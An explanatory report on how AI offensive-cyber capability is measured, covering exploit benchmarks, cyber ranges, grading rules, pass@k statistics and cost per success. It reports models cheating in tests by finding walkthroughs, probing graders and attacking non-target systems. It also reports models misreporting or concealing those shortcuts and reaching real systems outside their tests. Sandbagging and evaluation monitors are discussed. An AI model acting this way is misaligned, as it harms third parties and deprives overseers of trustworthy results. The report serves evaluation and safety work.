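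When nobody knows how many of a test's flaws can be exploited, the scoring can also penalise good judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model often stopped early after deciding the flaw was not exploitable. If it was right about some of those flaws, it saved time and gave an answer a maintainer would value, but it still scored zero on them.

Including only flaws that already have exploits would give a test a known maximum score, but published exploits can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Wang and colleagues see the lack of complete solutions as a partial protection against this. Evaluators who want a known maximum could commission exploits and keep them private, which would be expensive for 898 flaws but feasible for a few dozen.

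### When a model reaches the top

A test is saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench appeared in May, and Mythos Preview scored well below the maximum. By 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, so ExploitBench was saturated in less than four months.

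That perfect score establishes that 100% is achievable on ExploitBench. It is less clear evidence of Astra's ability, because the flaws date from 2024 onwards and their patches are public, so Astra's training data may have included them.

In response, OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack. These results are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, although OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own model. They cannot show how much contamination affected the original result, because a lower score on newer flaws could mean that those flaws are harder.

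A test can stay useful for longer if it is scored differently. In Anthropic's SCONE-bench, models try to steal funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, in a local simulation. An updated version used 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, and Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, so a count of successful attacks could not show further improvement. But Anthropic scores the test by the simulated money taken, and a better model could still extract more from the same contracts. Mythos Preview took $35 million, against about $20 million for the next model. However, the total depends heavily on how much money happened to be in a few contracts, so taking twice as much does not mean a model is twice as skilled.

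### Why finding flaws is harder to score than exploiting them

In an exploitation benchmark, the evaluator already knows where the flaw is. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program, so an evaluator who asks a model to find them can count what it finds but not what it misses. Someone also has to rule out the false positives, so a model that lists a hundred suspicious lines may be less useful than one that lists three real flaws.

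Discovery tests also become less useful as flaws are fixed. Once a model has found a zero-day and the maintainers have fixed it, later models can be tested on it only in the old version, and they may have read about the fix. Evaluators could plant their own flaws and so have a complete list of them, but planted flaws may not resemble the subtle ones that years of human review have missed.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using 40 flaws for which bug-bounty programmes had already paid researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. It tested detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw as separate tasks, and varied how much the model was told about the flaw in advance. The five AI agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws when told which one to attack. The best agents scored only 5% on detection. These agents are old, but the gap illustrates how much a hint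 helps, and every exploitation benchmark provides one.

In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, the evaluators set an objective on current, real software or hardware, and the model can reach it through any flaw it finds, without a list of known flaws. A success is excellent evidence because the objective is verifiable, but a failure is ambiguous because there may have been no way to reach the objective.

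FrontierCyber's difficulty ratings are predictions, and they didn't match these two models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so "it can solve Hard challenges" is less impressive than it sounds. But neither model solved any challenges in the top class, Elite.

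ExploitGym produced some of the better evidence about discovery by accident. Mythos Preview fetched the hidden string in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one supplied. GPT-5.5 fetched the string in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the main score, which is right for a test of exploiting a particular flaw, but they regard them as an important sign of capability. Some may not be discoveries, since the models could have already known about other flaws in old versions of the software.

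### Scenarios with several steps

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that the company moved beyond single tasks because recent models had mostly saturated its existing tests, including the hard ones, and because real operations require an attacker to link many tasks together. At the time, no model Irregular had tested could solve any of its new scenarios.

Models have since improved a lot on tests of this kind. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's set of ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt it and recover when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

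A scenario can expose a weakness that separate tasks miss. If a model completes each of ten steps 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the whole sequence about 60% of the time. A model that can detect a mistake and try another approach can do much better with the same skill at each step. But there are only ten scenarios, and outsiders can't easily judge how closely they resemble real operations because Irregular's tests are proprietary.

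### AISI's ranges from April to December 2026

Cyber ranges test long attacks too. In one range, The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps as falling into nine milestones, which let evaluators give credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, including unfinished runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

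AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computing, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Someone who read only the test's name and score could have concluded, without support from the runs, that power stations were safe from the model.

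The reassurance would not have lasted, because a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower that spring. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports this result and the results for GPT-5.5.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | None |
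| Later that spring | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Later that spring | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Later that spring | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

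(With so few runs, a difference such as 1 against 3 could easily be luck.)

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it. AISI gave it stronger security controls than The Last Ones has and did not plant a route through it. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. They started with a connection to the network but no login credentials.

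An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, so it is fair to exclude that run. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are not conclusive. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The Zero Energy range went from unsolved to saturated on its first use. Both Astra models reached the goal every time, so success rate cannot rank them, but speed still can. Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The five hours quoted in headlines was the newer model's fastest run. Some coverage compared it with the five months AISI had needed, but Thesis9 notes that AISI spent those months building the test. Measuring uplift would require knowing how long human attackers take on the same range.

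### What the conditions do to the Zero Energy result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which can greatly affect the results. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit. However, the researchers did not try to get around the filters, as a determined attacker would.

Nobody was watching the range for intruders, so AISI's result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once noticed. This is probably the most important gap, because evasion is the skill on which Irregular found no real improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

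A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the outer edge. AISI treats this as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is good evidence that the models can go from a foothold to control of the research systems, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

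Zorz lists several smaller ways the range differed from a real company's network. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both differences made the range easier. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no neglected old machines. That gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in, so the overall effect is unclear. The lack of internet access made the task harder.

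AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. It judged that the models did "original and experimental security research", testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. That is strong evidence that the attacks were novel, as the end-to-end condition for Critical requires. The evidence that they were "end-to-end" is weaker, because the models skipped most of the work of gaining access. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results do not show that OpenAI's models are better at this than Anthropic's or Google's.

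### Placing Kimi K3

The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026 addressed a different kind of claim, about how far the open-weight model Kimi K3 was behind the best closed models. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on The Last Ones and never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. Both results put it behind the leading American models.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3's single success in July was not clearly worse than Mythos Preview's three in April. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was level with most of the public models Lee and Brumley tested in May, and far behind Mythos Preview. These comparisons are rough, since the institutes may have used different settings from the earlier testers. But they suggest that Kimi K3 was closer to the leading models at working through a weak network than at writing difficult exploits, so anyone estimating that it was "a few months behind" would have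 to specify which skill they meant.

The network result may be more urgent for an open-weight model, because Moonshot AI cannot withdraw Kimi K3 and criminals have plenty of weakly defended networks to try it on. The ExploitBench result matters more for organisations that rely on strong software defences. But a count of zero in the top tier doesn't distinguish a model that can only crash the browser engine from one that nearly escapes the sandbox. Evaluators who test Kimi K3's successors should report the lower tiers too, because improvement would probably appear there first.

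## Run the tests so that the score can be trusted

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how the evaluator runs it. A model may fail to reach ExploitBench's top tier because it ran out of tokens, not because it lacks the skill, and it may capture every flag by finding the answers online. Evaluators therefore give the model more resources and check how it got its results.

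### Ways to underestimate a model

Most scores that are too low come from withholding something a real attacker would have. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that, so the scaffold has to help it keep track of earlier steps. For the tests in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI added a tool that condenses the history of a run as it grows. Without a similar tool, extra tokens may help little because the model loses the record of what it has already tried. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the improvement it saw came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

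Missing tools have a similar effect, because an agent that can't install the standard security software it needs has to write its own or give up. Safeguards left on can hide an ability completely, as OpenAI's filters did with GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

Sometimes a task is broken and cannot be solved. AISI once misconfigured a cyber challenge in this way, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before running it.

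Finally, a model that works out it is being tested could in principle fail on purpose to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also behave differently depending on whether it thinks the target is real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a research model that stopped attacking once it concluded that its target was real, and another model, Mythos 5, that continued after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. A cautious model could therefore score lower on a very realistic test and higher on an obviously artificial one. Evaluators can run the same task with different framings and compare the results. Reading the model's reasoning may also help, but models often leave out the part that matters.

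### The token budget

The Last Ones is the clearest example of a token budget determining a result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed that range with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview. AISI ran its ranges with up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

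Shorter tasks need large budgets too. About 8% of the tasks AISI used were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a particular model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the budget adds b percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling. It would reach 25% with 2 million, 30% with 4 million and 50% with 64 million. The formula works only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100% and some models stop improving much earlier.

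AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher estimate is shaky because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

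AISI used the 2.5 million token cap because the newest models otherwise succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon for them, and because a fixed cap makes it possible to compare models released years apart. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so giving every model the same low limit hides more of the newest models' ability than it does of older models' ability. Over the past year's releases, AISI's estimated trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

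It is therefore better to test at several token budgets and publish the whole curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens probably won't help, although a better scaffold still might.

### Answers, hints and careless graders

A benchmark's answers can reach a model through its training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. CAISI distinguishes this from solution contamination, where the model gets information during the test that it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Using a benchmark newer than the model rules out the first problem but not solution contamination.

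Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, and competitors had published walkthroughs of many of them. CAISI found in its own records that GPT-5 and o3, two older OpenAI models, sometimes searched for these walkthroughs and submitted the flags they found. Cutting off internet access doesn't fully solve the problem, because CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had left within reach.

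Hints also raise scores. CyberGym has four levels of help. At the first, the model gets only the vulnerable source code. The second adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a crash report, and the fourth adds the patch and the fixed version of the program. A score means little unless the evaluator states the level. Prompts can also give hints by accident, for example by naming the file that contains the flaw, which removes most of the search.

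A grader can also accept the wrong kind of success. In some CVE-Bench tasks, the model has to use a known flaw to make a server stop responding. Several models overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the automated grader gave them credit. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports such false successes in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, compared with at least 0.3% for the looked-up answers on Cybench. Even 4.8% can matter a lot when real successes are rare. If a model scored 13% and 4.8 points of that came from false successes, more than a third of its successes would be false.

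### Checking against the patched program

In CyberGym, an agent must produce an input that triggers a particular flaw, but a crash alone does not show which flaw caused it. *CyberGym* (2025) reports that agents sometimes trigger a different flaw by accident. The grader therefore runs each input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program and accepts it if only the unpatched version crashes. An input that triggers some other flaw should crash both, because the patch didn't fix that flaw.

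Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, tested how well this works by examining one full run of the model GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks. The score depends heavily on the grading rule:

| What counts as success | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The input crashes the unpatched program | 1,435 | 95.2% |
| It also leaves the patched program running | 1,286 | 85.3% |
| It also triggers the intended flaw | 1,187 | 78.8% |

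The second rule still accepts some wrong answers because the patched version may contain other fixes. In one task, the intended flaw was in the code that HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, uses to read one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input crashed a different part of the library. The patched version also included a fix for that part, so the input passed.

Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the accepted inputs triggered the wrong flaw, and they lacked the evidence to decide on another 10. Faulty task descriptions seem to be part of the problem. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. For those tasks, 40% of the accepted inputs triggered the wrong flaw, compared with 3.7% for tasks where Ding and Wu found no inconsistency.

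The rule also rejects some correct answers. Of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions, 20 triggered the intended flaw, perhaps because the official fix was incomplete. These figures are estimates because Ding and Wu relied mostly on automatic matching of crash reports and on an AI reviewer, and nobody has independently checked the verdicts.

Evaluators should keep the patched-version check because it takes little effort and removes a lot of false credit, but they should also check how the model succeeded. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work from compiled programs without source code, does both. It tests each crashing input on vulnerable and patched builds, and it counts an exploit only if the model retrieves a secret flag and an audit of its actions finds that it did so legitimately.

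### Prohibited shortcuts are common

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, analyses how often models break the rules of its cyber tests. It counts as cheating any attempt to reach the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to.

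The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the cheating rates in AISI's chart as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With samples of that size, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

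The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for answers. The reported rates count attempts, and AISI says that, to its knowledge, none of its published capability results include a successful one. AISI used an AI monitor to label the runs and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The monitor can also flag innocent runs, and AISI had to revise it several times to reduce these errors.

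Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable alternative. Models did not consistently report the shortcut, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

### How to grade a run that broke the rules

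A failed shortcut should not change the score. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench sometimes tried to guess flags, but none of the guesses succeeded. A model that later solves the task properly should get credit, provided the shortcut didn't help it.

Successful shortcuts are harder to grade. If a model captures the flag in 40 of 100 runs but uses forbidden means in 10 of those 40, counting every flag gives a score of 40%. Treating the 10 runs as failures gives 30%. Dropping them gives 30 out of 90, or 33%, which assumes that the model would have done about as well in those runs as in the others. That assumption may be wrong in either direction, because a model might take shortcuts mainly on tasks it can't solve otherwise, or on easy tasks because shortcuts are quicker.

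The best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the runs. If there is no time, evaluators should use 30% as the main score and report the 10 rule-breaking runs next to it. They should also describe the shortcuts. Looking up a walkthrough is poor evidence of hacking ability, but breaking into the scoring system is itself hacking, which a score of zero alone would hide.

Finding runs in which a model cheated takes a lot of reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives several AI reviewers the record of a run, the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each reviewer separately flags runs that succeeded because of a trick. CAISI averages their confidence ratings, and people then checked every case of successful cheating it reported. Sometimes even careful review can't make a test's score reliable. AISI says cheating significantly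 affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had acted on real systems outside their tests. OpenAI (2026) reported the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI found no evidence that these caused real-world harm.

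These figures can't be compared as rates of misbehaviour, because AISI's runs came from a single evaluation on a difficult challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, while Anthropic's review covered a wide range of tests. But even a very low rate matters when evaluators run a test many thousands of times with the model's safeguards off.

Evaluators have since changed how they run tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify before every evaluation that it is sealed. Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false. AISI still allows internet access in some tests, but its staff must now justify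 it each time.

Logging has changed too, because people can't stop an action if they read the log only afterwards. Anthropic's internal tests now use a classifier that watches for escape attempts as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person needs a clear rule about when to stop the evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

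Monitoring hacking tests is difficult because nearly everything in the logs looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* notes that existing tools flag most of the activity the tests are supposed to produce. Monitors have to account for the scope of each test, and they will still make mistakes.

These measures affect scores as well as safety. Without internet access, models can't look up solutions, but they also can't get tools that the evaluator didn't supply in advance. A monitor that ends a run by mistake may turn a success into a failure. OpenAI is also training its agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. That is sensible, but these agents may also give up on tasks that are just very hard. A drop in scores after the summer of 2026 could come from these changes, so anyone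 comparing results from before and after should first check the test conditions.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for running and reporting such tests. CAISI noted that consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible were only beginning to emerge. Ding and Wu's account of their GLM-5.3 run is a good example of what a record should contain:

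| Item | What to record | Ding and Wu's run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and how the tester reached it | GLM-5.3, through Zhipu AI's official service |
| Scaffold | Software, version, settings and tools | Claude Code 2.1.235 at maximum reasoning effort, with shell and file tools but no web tools |
| Help given | Everything the model received about the flaw | Source code and a description |
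| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | Four hours per task, with no token or turn limit |
| Runs | Attempts per task and reasons for repeating any | One attempt, repeated only after a service failure |
| Grading rule | What counts as success, and who or what checks it | The final input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one |

The exact version matters because developers keep updating models under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The rule for repeating runs matters because an evaluator who restarts failed attempts can raise a score without anyone noticing. Ding and Wu repeated attempts that a service failure interrupted but kept the result when the agent itself failed.

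For a cyber test, the record should also state which safeguards were on (the model's own refusals and any separate filters) and whether the network was sealed. It should list the runs that a monitor stopped and those that broke the rules, and explain how the evaluator scored them. None of this requires publishing the tasks, so companies with private tests can provide it too.

Evaluators should also keep the submitted inputs and the full logs, and store them securely if they contain working exploits. Another team can then apply a stricter grading rule to the old runs without paying for new ones. Once the developer has withdrawn the model, regrading old runs is the only practical way to correct a score.

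## Repeat the result and work out what it costs

Even a well-documented result can be luck. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so an evaluator who ran it only once would probably have recorded a failure but could have recorded a success. Repeating the attempt gives a success rate, which the evaluator can use to work out the cost of each success. Whether the result is a fluke or something an attacker could produce in bulk depends mostly on those two numbers and on how many different targets they hold for.

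### One attempt or sixteen

Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. So pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which we can call p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The same model can look weak or excellent depending on k:

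| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |

A developer whose model succeeds on 10% of attempts can truthfully report 72% at pass@12. A rival whose model succeeds three times as often will appear far behind if it reports its pass@1 score of 30%.

Published cyber scores mix these conventions, and some don't state k. Cheng and colleagues ran each ExploitBench setup three times per flaw. They credit Mythos Preview with 21 flaws across two setups combined, so the model had six attempts at each. SCONE-bench scores use the best of eight attempts. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym, about twice the 13% that Wang and colleagues measured, but doesn't state the number of attempts or the time limit. More attempts, longer runs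 or a better scaffold could explain the gap.

Using the formula to convert one kind of benchmark score into another usually doesn't work either, because a benchmark score is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of its tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. From the 55.9%, the formula predicts 96% within four. The prediction is much too high because Sol could solve some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and retrying does little for either group. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty for the model, the true pass@k is always lower than the formula predicts from the average.

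Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, which the formula doesn't account for. Anthropic's agents found far more vulnerabilities when they shared what they had learned than when they worked separately.

If an evaluator has n runs of one task with c successes, the standard estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

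estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Ten runs are too few to make this estimate reliable.

### What ten runs can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a common choice for small samples. Its lower end is the success rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 runs, solving p¹² = 0.025 gives a lower end of p = 0.735.

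These are the 95% intervals for some of AISI's range results:

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

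The interval for 3 of 10 is so wide that the true pass@5 could be anywhere from 29% to more than 99%.

One success in ten runs is enough to show that the model can do the task, provided the successful run was clean, because that claim needs only one example. Three successes in ten do not support the claim that it works about a third of the time. These counts also do not establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the older one. If the two were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but other evidence is needed to establish that.

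Twelve successes in twelve attempts support "usually works on this network" but not "never fails", because a model that fails one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve. AISI would need 72 successes in a row to put the lower end of the interval above 95%.

A score of zero does not prove that a model is incapable of a task. After no successes in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and it would take 368 straight failures to bring that upper bound below 1%. The result also applies only to the budget and tools used in the test. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges that earlier models could not solve under the company's test limits but newer models could.

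### The price of a success

In an invented example, a model finds a working exploit in 2% of runs, and each run costs $20. A success then takes 50 runs and costs $1,000 on average, but the actual cost varies widely. An attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 35 runs. Within 100 runs, which cost $2,000, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, so 13% of attackers would spend twice the average cost without getting a working exploit.

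The 2% is an estimate. If it came from 2 successes in 100 runs, the confidence interval runs from 0.24% to 7%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $280 to $8,200. Evaluators should publish that range with any cost per success, but they seldom do.

A 2% success rate is enough when success is obvious and a failed attempt wastes only the run itself. Writing an exploit for a program that anyone can download meets both conditions. The attacker runs the program on their own machine, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. A script can check whether each exploit worked, so nobody has to read the 98 runs in 100 that failed.

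Attacks on somebody else's live network are different because a failed attempt may be noticed. Say each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker keeps going until one of two things happens, and the chance that success comes first is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 2% and d at 10%, the attacker gets in 17% of the time, however much money they have. If the defenders notice only 1% of failures, that rises to 67%. A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts would get in 94% of the time even if the defenders notice 10% of failures. So against a monitored network, the success rate per attempt matters much more than the price, and pass@16 is almost irrelevant.

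An exploit has its own success rate, which is easy to confuse with how often the model manages to write one. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers pay for stability. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. A model that needs fifty runs to write an exploit that always works is more useful to an attacker than one that writes an unreliable exploit on every run.

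Low success rates are also expensive when a person has to judge each output. At the same 2% and $20 per run, if every run ends in a plausible report that an expert must spend an hour checking, at $100, the cost per success becomes ($20 + $100) ÷ 0.02 = $6,000. Halving the price of the model would then save only $500. Open-source maintainers are in roughly this position, except that other people choose to do the runs and pay for the tokens, while the maintainers spend the time checking the reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* post acknowledges that maintainers have to sift through thousands of reports, many of them low-quality false positives. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes kernel maintainers as being "completely overwhelmed".

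### A thousand runs at OpenBSD

The best-known example of a low success rate is Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Mythos Preview found a flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine, which Anthropic called the most critical finding of the search. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings.

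That is less than $20 a run on average, but the cost of the successful run doesn't help anyone plan a search, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A claim that a model found a serious flaw in OpenBSD for about $20 would be true only of that run.

The cost per useful finding depends on what Anthropic was looking for. If it wanted that particular flaw, or one as serious, the whole $20,000 counts, but if any of the findings would have been enough, the total can be divided among all of them. With forty findings (an invented figure, in the range of "several dozen"), each would cost up to $500. This figure assumes the lesser findings are worth having, and it leaves out the time people spent checking them.

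Repeating the search might cost much more or much less than the first search did. If exactly one of a thousand runs found the flaw, the interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. At $20 a run, the expected cost of finding it again is between $3,600 and $790,000. Even this range assumes that all thousand runs repeated the same attempt. If different runs looked at different parts of the code, the few that looked in the right place may have had a high chance of success, and the others were needed only because nobody knew where to look.

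Evaluators can measure a discovery rate more cheaply by testing on flaws they already know about. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, had found several bugs by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server and used them as a quick benchmark for OpenAI's o3. The model then found a zero-day in the same code, with no scaffold or tools. When the evaluator knows where the flaw is, the share of runs that find it is a proper estimate of the discovery rate, p. That estimate applies only to that flaw, and it probably overstates the model's ability if an expert has already cut the code down to a manageable piece.

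### From one target to many

A tester with a budget of 100 runs can attack one program 100 times to measure reliability, attack 100 programs once each to measure range, or do something in between. To judge scale, it is nearly always better to try more programs with fewer repeats. The clerk's nephew in the library example tried forty programs once each and succeeded on thirty, which gives an interval of 59% to 87% for the success rate on programs of that kind. At $30 a run, each success cost $40.

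The interval is useful only if the nephew chose the forty programs by a rule instead of picking the ones that looked vulnerable. *Aftershock* (2026), which tests whether an AI pipeline can turn known Linux flaws into attacks on Android phones, has a good rule: it starts from the upstream patches for all 10,301 Linux kernel flaws that received a CVE entry between January 2024 and September 2026. It also caps model spending at $1,250 per experiment. An exploit that would have cost $1,300 therefore counts as a failure, but readers know that in advance. *Aftershock* also reports how reliably the finished exploits work and whether they can be adapted to other devices, including physical Pixel phones.

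The largest result of this kind so far comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, which OpenAI introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same research software. The exploits are for local privilege escalation, so they let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it (root access). All the figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

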